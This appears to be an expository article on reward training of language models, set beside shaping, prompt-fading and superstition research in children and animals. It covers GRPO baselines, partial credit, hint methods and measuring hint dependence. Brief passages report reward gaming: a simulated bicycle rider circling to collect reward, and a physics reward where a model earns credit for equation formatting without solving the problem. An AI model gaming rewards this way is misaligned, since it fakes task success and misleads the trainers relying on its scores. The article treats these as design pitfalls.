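| Comparison | The learner's last $m$ responses | A group of responses to the same task prompt |
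| Requirement | The response ranked $k$ | The group's mean score |
| Share that passes | About $w$, which the teacher chooses | Depends on the scores |
| Response far above the requirement | Same reward as one just above it | Larger advantage |
| Response below the requirement | No reward | Negative advantage |

With graded scores, GRPO raises the requirement by itself. Suppose eight programs pass 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50 and 80 percent of their tests. The mean is 35 percent, so training makes the best three more likely and the other five less likely. Once the mean reaches 60 percent, a program that passes half its tests gets a negative advantage instead of the positive one it would have had before.

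With a pass-or-fail score, the requirement never changes. In any group with both correct and wrong answers, the correct ones score above the mean and the wrong ones below it, however good the model has become. The score also can't rank approximations to a correct answer, so this kind of training only partly resembles a percentile schedule.

Some researchers have replaced the mean with a quantile, which is almost the percentile rule. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the effect on pass-or-fail scores. Suppose the baseline is the median score in a group of eight answers. If two answers are correct, the median is 0, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets 0. If six are correct, the median is 1, so each correct answer gets 0 and each wrong one gets −1. The model therefore learns only from its successes on hard problems and only from its failures on easy ones,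 and a nearly correct answer is still scored the same as any other wrong answer.

GRPO actively lowers the probability of every below-average response, including one that a good teacher would recognize as a promising start. Withholding reward also weakens behavior in animals, but a teacher who doesn't reward a short gaze does nothing more to discourage it.

### Credit for partial success

A program can earn partial credit by passing some tests and failing others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of credit to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to solve puzzles that it initially could not solve at all. The puzzles came from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a written notation for the factories, so the model could not have learned it from existing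 text. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only tapes that contained a certain sequence of colors. Before training, the model failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

Pass-or-fail training made no progress because every attempt in every group scored zero. Rewarding the share of tests passed produced some progress, but it leveled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. The model was still receiving steady reward for partly correct programs and had stopped getting closer to fully correct ones.

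Sun and colleagues then took the partly trained model and withdrew the partial credit. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 percent of its programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model learned to solve the whole family.

Rare successes could help explain the long flat stretch. Each step included 768 attempts, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the model would have succeeded about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. Under the standard GRPO formula, a lone success among 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87, so even a few dozen could have had a considerable effect.

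This meets all three requirements for a real counterpart of shaping. The model made no progress at first because it never did what would earn the reward, and credit for approximations got it started. It then got stuck because the approximations still earned reward, and a stricter requirement restarted its progress. But the recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial scores rose a little and leveled off, and the model never solved a puzzle.

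Partial credit has been disappointing on ordinary programming problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with rewards based on either pass-or-fail scores or the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, partial credit led early but finished almost level with pass-or-fail, with 40.9 percent of attempts correct compared with 40.6 percent. For another model, Qwen3-4B, pass-or-fail was ahead by 46.4 to 44.2 percent. When each model had 16 attempts at a problem, pass-or-fail did better in all four comparisons, by about two points.

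Li and colleagues also tried a schedule much like Sun's, with partial credit for the first 256 steps and pass-or-fail scores for the remaining 512. The model again ended at 40.6 percent. Partial credit also didn't help the model solve many new problems. Of 3,521 training problems, it solved 45 only with partial credit and 52 only with pass-or-fail scores, and 774 stayed unsolved either way.

The two results probably differ because the problems were different. Sun's 742 training puzzles all needed much the same trick, so a success on one helped with the rest. Li's unsolved problems were scattered through a mixed collection, and each problem came up only about 14 times during training. Most of the other problems were already within the model's reach, so pass-or-fail scores gave it enough to learn from.

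Partial credit can also reward the wrong programs. In one of Li's problems, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. One attempt multiplied everything together and then divided, which passed 84 percent of the tests before the enormous numbers made it run out of time. Another attempt had a sounder approach but passed fewer tests because of a bug. GRPO gave the first attempt the larger advantage, even though its method was too slow to solve the problem.

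To see how common this was, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which every attempt in the group had failed. They had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, separate the programs that needed only a small fix from those that used an unsuitable method. Both kinds appeared in 318 problems, and in 36.5 percent of these, a program with an unsuitable method had the top score. In 57.4 percent of all 392 problems, training would have made at least one unsuitable program more likely and at least one fixable program less likely. The researchers also made a trial update on each group and found that the probability of a known correct solution hardly changed, because the effects of different attempts largely canceled out.

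DeepSeek-R1's sorting may contain errors, but the trial updates support the same conclusion and don't depend on that sorting. A teacher rewards "baw" because it leads toward "ball," and would not reward a louder "buh" just for being easier to hear. The share of tests a program passes measures how much of the job it does now, which can be a poor guide to how close it is to one that does the whole job.

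Some partial credit has even less to do with the task. *Physics-R1* (2026) compared right-or-wrong scoring of physics answers with a five-component reward, and recommends right-or-wrong scoring. Under the five-component reward, a model could earn partial credit by typesetting its equations in the expected format without solving the problem.

Even a small bonus of this kind can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and one gets 0.05 for neat formatting while the others get nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the neat answer an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a single correct answer would have received. The bonus matters much less in groups that contain correct answers, so it does the most damage on hard problems, which partial credit was supposed to help with.

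Small bonuses for single tokens may do nothing. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), three versions with a low weight, each repeated 14 times, scored within three percentage points of training on the final answer alone. Higher weights lowered performance.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Researchers encountered this problem long before they trained language models by reward. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal, rewarding it for getting closer. The rider learned to go around in circles. It earned a reward while moving toward the goal and lost nothing while moving away, so it could keep earning rewards without ever arriving.

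Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, such as closeness to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then adds a bonus of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring the discount, the rider gains a point for coming a meter closer and loses it again for riding a meter away, so a full circle earns nothing.

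Over a whole attempt, from $s_0$ to $s_T$, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer gives the final situation a potential of zero, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the attempt began. The bonus therefore changes the total reward for every way of acting by the same amount and doesn't affect which is best. It can still speed up learning, because feedback arrives along the way instead of only at the end.

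The same cancellation makes the method useless in ordinary GRPO. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and $s_0$ is the task prompt. If the software adds up the undiscounted bonuses and gives each response one total score, all the responses in a group gain or lose the same amount. Their mean changes by that amount too, so no advantage changes. The bonuses can help only if the software credits separate parts of a response.

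The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best behavior. In Sun's puzzles, a program that passed every test earned the highest possible partial credit, so the best behavior was the same under both rewards, but the model still got stuck.

### Easier problems as approximations

When answers can only be right or wrong, a trainer can still build up to a hard task by starting with easier problems. Engineers call such a sequence a curriculum. Sun and colleagues tested two curricula on the same Manufactoria puzzles, without partial credit as a warm-up. Both began with three basic families of puzzles. One then moved on to recognizing repeated patterns of colors, and the other to puzzles in which the colors stood for binary digits and the factory had to compare numbers.

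The two intermediate families were about equally hard, but only one helped. After practicing on patterns, the model mastered nearly all the target puzzles, which also involved finding a pattern in the tape. After practicing on numbers, its success rate stayed low. This is a single comparison, but it agrees with Li's finding about partial credit. An intermediate step has to contain part of what the final task needs, not just be easier.

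The trainer must also decide how easy the problems should be. Pass-or-fail scores vary most when the model succeeds half the time. With success rate $p$, their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50 percent but 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent. A trainer who picks problems the model solves about half the time gives it roughly the same mix of success and failure that a percentile schedule with $w = 0.5$ gives a child. The percentile schedule recalculates its requirement after every response, but the trainer has to keep measuring the model and replacing problems that have become too easy.

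### Where new behavior comes from

The boy who wanted the ball said "baw" because "buh" had stopped working. Animals also reliably vary their behavior when a response stops working. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment by Antonitis in which rats earned food by poking their noses anywhere along a slot 50 centimeters wide. The rats settled on much the same place while food kept coming, but their pokes spread out again when it stopped.

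Benavides and colleagues measured the effect in six rats with five levers, of which only the middle one earned condensed milk. They calculated how widely each rat spread its presses as

$$U = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of presses on lever $i$. The result is 0 bits if the rat always presses the same lever and about 2.3 bits if it uses all five equally. This is the same entropy formula that researchers apply to a model's next-token probabilities. During training, the rats scored between 0.1 and 1.3 bits. After the milk stopped, they scored between 1.1 and 2.0, and all six had gone up.

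The rats also moved to a chamber with different lights and smells when the milk stopped, which may account for some of the change. Antonitis's experiment is better evidence because he removed and restored the food more than once, and the variation changed each time. The extra variety doesn't last, so a teacher who withholds a reward has to reward the new behavior before the learner stops trying. By the sixth session without milk, most of Benavides's rats pressed the middle lever less than once every two minutes.

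Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, argue that behavior can't develop beyond its existing limits without a continued source of variation, because selection only narrows it. They discuss experiments in which pigeons earned food only for a sequence of pecks that differed from their recent ones. The birds' sequences became more varied. Some researchers think the food reinforced variety itself, but Nergaard and Holth think it more likely that each sequence gained strength when it earned food and lost strength when repeating it earned nothing, so no sequence could dominate.

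A language model's outputs vary because each token is drawn at random. Under pass-or-fail scoring, when every attempt in a group fails, training leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so the model is no more likely to try something new on its next attempt. When some attempts pass and others fail, training makes the failures less likely, but most of the probability this frees goes to alternatives that were already likely.

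Training also tends to reduce the variety of methods a model uses. A model can earn a positive advantage by using the same method each time it meets a problem, so the reward doesn't encourage it to develop a second one. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) tracked scores while models learned to operate phone apps. Scores within a group often differed widely before training, but afterward many groups had almost identical scores, especially those with an average near the maximum.

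Scores converge partly because the model is succeeding. But eight answers can get the same score because they are different correct solutions or because they all repeat one mistake. A trainer who sees scores converge has to read the answers or measure their entropy to tell which has happened.

The choice of baseline can slow the loss of entropy. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), a quantile baseline preserves at least as much entropy as any other baseline between 0 and 1 on problems the model usually solves. It leaves the common successes alone and makes only the rare failures less likely. On problems the model usually fails, it instead limits the growth of entropy, which guards against answers becoming too random. The proof uses a simplified version of the update, and preserving entropy doesn't by itself produce new behavior.

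So the teacher's side of shaping carries over to language models better than the learner's side. A trainer can reward approximations, tighten the requirement and choose intermediate steps much as a teacher does, but withholding the reward doesn't make a model try new responses.

### When to raise or lower the requirement

When attempts are scored pass or fail, a workable range is a success rate between 10 and 90 percent on a problem, because at least 57 percent of groups of eight attempts will then contain both passes and failures. If the model succeeds more often than that, the trainer can move on to a harder problem. If it succeeds less often, an easier problem that needs the same method is likely to teach it more. These limits come from calculation rather than from an experiment.

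Harrington's advice to wait for two steady sessions makes sense for models too, because test scores are noisy and one good result may be luck. If a model with a true success rate of 50 percent tries 100 problems once each, its measured rate will typically be off by about five points.

Partial credit is most useful when no attempt earns full marks. Before using it, a trainer can collect some failed attempts, mark the ones that a small fix would rescue, and check whether those get the higher scores. If they don't, the partial credit will teach the wrong thing. If they do, it is best withdrawn when the partial scores level off, even if full successes are still rare. Sun and colleagues withdrew it when full successes were still below 1 percent.

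If performance collapses after a change, the trainer can load a copy of the model saved before the change and try a smaller step. Because a step that proves too large is easy to undo, a trainer can risk larger steps than a teacher can.

The hardest case is when partial scores level off and no attempt fully succeeds, as Sun found with the harder puzzles. A stricter requirement won't help because no attempt would meet it. The trainer has to supply the missing behavior through a demonstration, a related family of problems, or a hint that gives away part of the solution.

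## Removing hints without creating dependence on them

Help that gets a learner started can be hard to take away. *An Assessment of Treatment Options for Pre-existing Prompt Dependence in Children* (Gorgan, 2017) gives the example of a child who asks for milk only after an adult says, "What do you want?" The child knows how to ask and may want the milk well before the question comes, but the question has become the cue for asking. Behavior analysts call it prompt dependence when a learner responds correctly only when the help is present.

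Suppose a teacher shows a boy a toy frog in mid-jump and waits five seconds. If he says nothing, she says "frog jumping" and he repeats it. He gets a cracker whether he names the action himself or copies her. Copying is easy and nearly always right, and he only has to wait a few seconds to do it. The cracker follows the waiting as well as the words, so it may strengthen both. Gorgan quotes earlier researchers, McClannahan and Krantz, who thought this could explain why many autistic children who can talk don't speak until someone instructs them to.

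If learners wait for help because helped and unaided answers earn the same reward, rewarding helped answers less should reduce the waiting. *Effects of two variations of differential reinforcement on prompt dependency* (Cividini-Motta and Ahearn, 2013) tested this with four autistic learners. According to Gorgan's summary, all four had waited for help on at least 80 percent of trials in a matching task. When helped and unaided answers earned the same favorite reward, none learned the new skill. Three did best when a helped answer earned a less attractive reward, and one did best when it earned nothing.

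Equal reward doesn't always lead to dependence, though. Barall and Shillingsburg (2026), in *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism*, taught 12 children to point at things they wanted. A child got the toy or snack whether he pointed with or without help, and nine of the 12 learned to point without help after 12 to 51 short sessions. Barall and Shillingsburg suggest that pointing without help may have brought the item sooner, which would have made it slightly more rewarding. The teachers also kept reducing the help, so a child who waited for it got less and less of it.

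### Ways to withdraw help

Barall and Shillingsburg used most-to-least fading, which starts with enough help to guarantee a correct response. For most of the children, the teacher began by forming the child's hand into a point and guiding it to the item. Once she felt the finger start to extend by itself, she guided the hand only part of the way. Next she demonstrated pointing and added a little guidance, then only demonstrated it, and finally waited up to five seconds without helping.

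A teacher can also delay the help without changing it. In *Transfer of stimulus control*, Touchette taught three boys with severe intellectual disabilities to press a red key rather than a white one. He then put black figures on the keys, and each correct press delayed the red color by another half second on the next trial. Eventually the boys pressed the correct key before the red appeared, so they must have been using the figures. Delay also discourages waiting, because a learner who waits for the help gets the reward later.

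The teacher can also offer a richer reward for unaided answers, as Cividini-Motta and Ahearn did. According to Schreibman and colleagues, teaching during everyday activities reduces dependence on prompts.

Gorgan and Kodak (2019), in *Comparison of interventions to treat prompt dependence for children with developmental disabilities*, compared three treatments in three learners who already depended on help. Under richer reward, an unaided answer earned praise and a treat, and a helped answer earned only praise. Under fading, both kinds of answer earned the treat, but the teacher shortened her help from "frog jumping" to "frog ju" to "fr." In the third treatment, she waited ten seconds and never helped. Gorgan's thesis, which covers the same work, gives the number of sessions each learner needed to reach 80 percent unaided accuracy twice in a row:

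| Learner | Richer reward for unaided answers | Fading | Longer wait, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph, 16 | Not mastered | 8 | 4 |
| Benny, 14 | 6 | Not mastered | Not mastered |
| Mario, 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Each treatment had its own task, such as washing or drying laundry for Ralph, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. But Ralph mastered his failed task in two sessions after the researchers moved it to the no-help treatment, and Benny mastered his fading task in three after they moved it to the richer-reward treatment. Mario reached mastery before his teacher had begun to shorten her help, so fading can't explain his success. A fourth child in the thesis, Finn, also mastered a set of words that received no treatment, so his results are uninformative.

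Taking away all the help works only if the learner already has the skill, which is probably why Ralph and Benny needed different treatments. Ralph's quick success suggests that he could already do his chores and was waiting for instructions. Benny rarely gave a correct answer in the no-help treatment, and he mastered that set only after a long stretch of richer reward, with repeated practice after errors.

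*Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior* (Weyman, Imler and Kelly, 2024) describes a 16-year-old autistic girl who injured herself to get toys. The researchers taught her to press "Toys, please" on a tablet instead, and gradually increased the delay before they helped her from zero to 18 seconds. Delaying help had worked for Touchette's boys, but this girl pressed the button less and less and finally stopped pressing it without help.

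Weyman and colleagues then alternated four treatments. She averaged 0.6 unaided presses per minute when a therapist guided her finger after 15 seconds, 0.5 when unaided presses earned attention as well as toys, 0.3 under fading, and 0.3 with no help. She pressed the same button throughout, so what she learned under one treatment could carry over to the others. With no help, she began at zero and took about as many sessions to improve as she did under physical guidance. She also tended to avoid social contact, and Weyman and colleagues suspect that she pressed early to avoid being touched. When the therapists later stopped helping, she kept asking for toys, and her self-injury eventually fell to zero. The package worked for her, but we can't tell from this study which part was responsible.

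### What a hint changes in a model

In reward training with hints, the developer adds part of a solution, or advice about it, to the task prompt. Write $x$ for the task, $h$ for the hint and $y$ for the model's response. A positive advantage then raises

$$\log p(y \mid x, h),$$

but in use the model has no hint, so what matters is $p(y \mid x)$. The same weights produce both probabilities, and raising one often raises the other. Nothing in the update guarantees it.

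Suppose a problem needs an unusual substitution followed by routine algebra. Working alone, the model finds the substitution 2 percent of the time and then gets the algebra right 30 percent of the time, so it solves the problem in 0.6 percent of attempts. A hint that gives the substitution raises this to 30 percent. Success with the hint depends only on the algebra, so reward training improves the algebra. If the model learns to get the algebra right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds in 90 percent of attempts with the hint but only 1.8 percent without it, because it still finds the substitution only 2 percent of the time.

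A milder hint, such as "look for a substitution," leaves the model to find the substitution itself. Successful attempts then contain the missing step in the model's own words, so the update is more likely to raise the probability of that step when the hint is gone.

### Giving hints only after failure

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, let the model write its own hints, but only for problems it has just failed. For each problem, the procedure is:

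1. The model makes a group of attempts without a hint, usually eight.
2. If any attempt is correct, the software trains on that group as usual.
3. If all are wrong, the model reads a reference solution, writes a short plan based on it, and tries again with the plan in the task prompt.
4. If those attempts all fail too, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level.
5. The software trains on the final group, treating each response as an answer to the task plus the plan.

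Liao and colleagues first say to add a hint when all the answers in a group get the same score, which would include groups where every answer is right. Their algorithm adds one only when every answer is wrong, which makes more sense because the model doesn't need a hint for a question it already gets right.

The next time a problem comes up, the model again starts without a hint. This closely resembles least-to-most prompting, in which a teacher offers the least help first and adds more only if the learner fails. Hints disappear as the model improves, and one of the models did use fewer as training went on.

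The researchers trained three models on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested them without hints on six benchmarks, including two years of the AIME competition. Self-hinting raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO from 21.9 to 23.9 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, from 41.1 to 42.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 68.7 to 70.0 for Qwen3-4B. Llama had the most to gain, because under GRPO it failed to solve 40 percent of its training problems even once. Self-hinting reduced that share to 30 percent. Training Qwen2.5-7B took 2.3 times as long with self-hinting as with GRPO.

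Liao and colleagues also tried to prevent dependence by training directly on $p(y \mid x)$. The model still wrote its answers with a hint, but the update treated them as answers to the task alone. On a set of very hard problems, this lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.2 to 56.5 percent, probably because the model would rarely have written those answers without the hint. Training on them is closer to imitating someone else's work, and Liao and colleagues describe such updates as much less stable when rewards are rare.

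### Preferring hints the model could do without

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to solve problems and a second to write hints for it. When the first model fails all eight attempts at a problem, the hint writer receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The software discards any that reveal the answer or a key calculation. The first model then makes eight attempts with each remaining hint and learns from the eight made with the highest-scoring hint. The scores of all four hints serve as rewards for the hint writer.

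A hint's score has two parts. One is the chance that it produces a group with both right and wrong answers. The other is a penalty for reliance, which compares how likely a correct response is with and without the hint:

$$\rho(y) = \log p(y \mid x, h) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

A response that is 20 times as likely with the hint as without it has a reliance of $\log 20$, or about 3, and a response that is equally likely either way has a reliance of zero.

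Let $s_h$ be the success rate with the hint, $s$ the success rate without it, and $\bar\rho$ the average reliance of the correct hinted responses. Xia and colleagues show that

$$\bar\rho = \log\frac{s_h}{s} + D,$$

where $D$ measures how differently the correct responses are distributed with and without the hint. $D$ is never negative, so

$$s \ge s_h\, e^{-\bar\rho}.$$

If half of the hinted attempts succeed and their average reliance is 3, the model must already succeed without the hint at least 2.5 percent of the time.

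This result describes the model at one moment and doesn't predict how much an update will improve its unaided work. It also means that no useful hint can have zero reliance. A hint that raises success from 1 to 50 percent has an average reliance of at least $\log 50$, or 3.9. At best, the penalty can favor hints that help just enough. Xia and colleagues divide reliance by response length, so the inequality doesn't apply directly to the number they use.

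The penalty changed the hints. For a geometry problem about the path of an intersection point, a hint writer trained with the penalty suggested describing the point with a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. A writer trained without the penalty used 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations. One in eight attempts succeeded with the short hint and three in eight with the long one. At those rates, 66 percent of groups would be mixed with the short hint and 98 percent with the long one, so without the penalty the long hint would earn more reward.

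On the same six benchmarks, again without hints, Llama-3.2-3B reached 24.6 percent with the penalty and 23.7 percent without it. Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.2 percent with it and 42.7 percent without. Without the penalty, reliance on hints climbed steadily during training and reduced their benefit, but both models still did better than under ordinary GRPO. Each training step with this method takes 2.6 times as long as under GRPO for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama.

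### Removing hints on a schedule

In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prepare the hints before training begins. GPT-4 splits a reference solution into steps and rates each from 1 to 5, mainly by how much the rest of the solution depends on it. Problems the model solves in at most 15 percent of attempts get the three highest-rated steps as hints. Those it solves in 15 to 35 percent of attempts get one step, and easier problems get none. Every second time a problem comes up in training, the software removes its lowest-rated remaining hint, so even the hardest problems have no hints left after six appearances.

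One example is a puzzle about chickens, rabbits and geese that requires noticing that there are as many geese as chickens. None of 16 attempts succeeded without a hint. Giving the first three steps of the solution raised success to about 6 percent, but giving only the key step raised it to 28 percent. Giving the three most valuable steps raised it to 44 percent.

The method raised a small model, Nemotron-1.5B, from 55.5 to 62.6 percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. This gain doesn't show how much the hints contributed, because 55.5 is the score before any reward training. The comparison is better for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which scored 58.8 percent after ordinary GRPO and 62.9 percent after the puzzle-pieces method. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same model scored 31.9 percent after GRPO and 36.8 percent after training with hints.

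Fang and colleagues used only problems that the model already solved in 10 to 40 percent of attempts. With 16 attempts per group, at least 81 percent of groups would have contained both correct and incorrect attempts without any hints. Their results therefore provide little evidence about problems the model never solves, where a trainer most needs hints.

### Do permanent hints leave a model dependent?

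All three papers compare hints with and without some safeguard against dependence. The safeguard is a hint level that adapts to failure in self-hinting, the reliance penalty in Learning to Hint, and scheduled removal in the puzzle-pieces method. The scores come from tests without hints:

| Method and model | GRPO without hints | Hints without the safeguard | Hints with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
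| Self-hinting, Qwen3-4B on very hard problems | – | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Learning to Hint, Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Learning to Hint, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Puzzle pieces, Nemotron-1.5B | – | 60.8 | 62.6 |

The safeguard helped every time, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. In the puzzle-pieces comparison, removing the hints gave better results on all six benchmarks. Liao and colleagues also tested a version of self-hinting that uses less compute and can raise a problem's hint level but never lower it. It scored 0.4 to 1.1 points below the full version on their three models. These differences are small, and reward training varies from run to run, but they are all in the same direction.

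Fang and colleagues' results are what we would expect if training with fixed hints made the model dependent on them, although they argue that their data show no growing dependence. They reason that a dependent model should do worse when the hints are gone. The model trained with fixed hints did do worse without them, scoring 60.8 percent, while the model whose hints they withdrew scored 62.6. They cite these scores as evidence against dependence, but elsewhere in the paper they blame the lower score on overreliance.

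They also argue that the model kept its advantage when it had many attempts at each problem, which suggests that its solutions stayed varied. This evidence comes from the model whose hints they had withdrawn, so it can't show what fixed hints do. A model could also write varied solutions with a hint and still fail without one.

The lower score doesn't prove dependence either, because fixed hints may have made the problems too easy, so that the model got more groups entirely correct and learned nothing from them. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to test both models with hints as well as without. If the model trained on fixed hints did better than the other model with hints but worse without them, that would be good evidence of dependence. If it did worse on both, it would simply have learned less.

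### Measuring dependence during training

A trainer can check for dependence by giving the model the same problems with and without hints at regular intervals. The measure is helped accuracy minus unaided accuracy. At training step $t$,

$$D_t = a_t^{\text{hint}} - a_t^{\text{no hint}}.$$

The problems and hints should stay the same from one test to the next, and the model shouldn't practice on them in between. Otherwise the gap may change because the hints became weaker or because the model memorized the answers.

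For the substitution problem, the record might look like this:

| Training step | With hint | Without hint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.6% | 29.4 points |
| 100 | 50% | 1.0% | 49.0 points |
| 200 | 70% | 1.4% | 68.6 points |
| 300 | 90% | 1.8% | 88.2 points |

The trainer's reward curve would look excellent because it would show only the helped column. In use, without hints, the model would still fail about 98 times in 100.

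The training still helps somewhat. If the trainer now removes the hint, about 13 percent of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 5 percent at the start. The model has become better at algebra, so it is more likely to earn a reward when it finds the substitution. Fading can therefore work even when the gap has grown.

The gap can also grow when the model is making real progress. Suppose a milder hint had taught the model to find the substitution 40 percent of the time, with the algebra again 90 percent reliable. Unaided accuracy would be 36 percent, and accuracy with the hint could still be 90 percent. The gap would be 54 points, wider than at the start, even though the model had learned a great deal. The trainer therefore needs to look at both accuracies, because the warning sign is a gap that widens while unaided accuracy stays flat.

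Gorgan used much the same test to choose learners. They qualified if they responded correctly on at least 80 percent of opportunities with help and no more than 20 percent without it, a gap of at least 60 points. The three papers on hints test their final models only without hints, so their benchmark results can't show the gap. The closest evidence is that Xia and colleagues found reliance rose when they left out the penalty.

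### How far the likeness goes

Children and models that depend on help both succeed with it and fail without it, but the causes only partly match. Both earn their rewards while the help is present, so their responses can come to depend on it. A child can also wait for help, and rewarding correct responses equally with and without help strengthens the waiting. A model can't hold out for a hint. In self-hinting, a group of failed attempts does trigger a hint, but the software then trains on the hinted group instead, so it never rewards the failures.

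The remedies also carry over only in part. Gradual withdrawal seems to help models, though the measured benefit is small. A richer reward for unaided answers, which worked for several of the children, has no effect under GRPO in its simplest form. If every attempt in a group has the same hint, halving the score for a correct answer leaves the advantages unchanged, because rescaling every score in a group doesn't affect them. The trainer would have to reduce the advantages directly for hinted groups. Learning to Hint instead changes the reward of the hint writer, which is more like training the teacher to help less.

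The likeness is therefore partial. The most useful lesson from Ralph and Benny is to find out what the learner can do without help before deciding how to withdraw it. If a model sometimes solves a problem without the hint, the trainer can remove the hint at once and let reward strengthen those successes. If it never does, removing the hint leaves nothing to reward, so a weaker hint is the better next step.

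## Habits rewarded by coincidence

When a child waits, answers and then gets a cracker, the cracker may strengthen the waiting as well as the answering. Skinner thought a reward could strengthen a behavior even when nobody was teaching anything. His *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes what hungry pigeons did when a clock gave them food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing.

Six of the eight birds developed a habit so distinct that two observers could count it and agree perfectly. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, a third repeatedly tossed its head up, and two swung their heads from side to side. The sixth made pecking movements toward the floor without touching it.

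Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens a behavior that merely happened to precede it. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more. That makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives, which strengthens the turning again. Long gaps between feedings work against this because the bird repeats the habit many times without food and has more time to do other things. Skinner found 15-second gaps very effective and one-minute gaps much less so.

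An established habit could survive longer gaps between feedings. One bird was fed once a minute, and its sharp head movement slowly grew into a hop from one foot to the other. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly ceased. The hop came back when he restarted the food. After he extinguished it a second time and restarted the food, the bird began walking around the cage instead, and the hop never returned. He compared these habits to the rituals people use to change their luck at cards.

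### What the pigeons were probably doing

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that Skinner's paper contains only one measured record, that of the hopping bird, and otherwise reports what he saw. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, observed their birds more systematically. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. Simmelhag pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behavior so that they could work out what a bird was likely to be doing in each second after food.

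Just after eating, some birds turned in quarter circles, some flapped their wings and some pecked at the floor. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked the wall that held the feeder. If coincidence had selected the behavior that came just before food, that behavior should have differed from bird to bird, but the birds acted most alike at that point.

The way the pecking began is also a problem for Skinner's explanation. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes a bird that at first did something else just before food. If Skinner were right, the coincidence with food should have kept strengthening that behavior. Instead, the bird abruptly switched to pecking, which it had rarely done before, and pecking remained its main behavior just before food for the next 29 sessions.

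In the first of nine experiments in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) never saw a pigeon peck the wall. Within the first two days, all four birds were stepping back and forth along it, bobbing their heads, swinging their necks and bumping it with their breasts, in almost the same way. Skinner's list includes several of these movements, so he may have seen parts of one common pattern and mistaken each for a separate habit.

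The similarity alone doesn't refute Skinner, because if all pigeons tend to stay near the feeder when food is due, coincidence would strengthen that habit in all of them. Two of the other experiments are harder to explain by coincidence. Timberlake and Lucas taught two birds to turn in circles for food and two to peck the wall, then switched to free food. Turning and pecking should have kept coinciding with food, but the birds tended to adopt the usual movements along the wall. In another experiment, the birds got no food if they were near the feeder during the last three seconds before it was due. They still tended to go there, and so lost food.

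Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding brings out the movements pigeons naturally use to look for food. When they put the feeder in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it, much as pigeons do when they search the ground. Other species fit this explanation too. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, doves on such a schedule behave much like pigeons, but chickens scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

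Skinner stood by his observation in a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*, where he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. But he didn't report counts that would settle the matter, and the researchers who did count found much less variety.

The evidence from people is also weak. In an experiment by Ono, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, 20 students could operate three levers while rewards arrived on a schedule that the levers did not affect. Only three students developed lasting superstitious habits. Even their habits are hard to interpret, because a student who forms a theory about the levers may keep acting on it.

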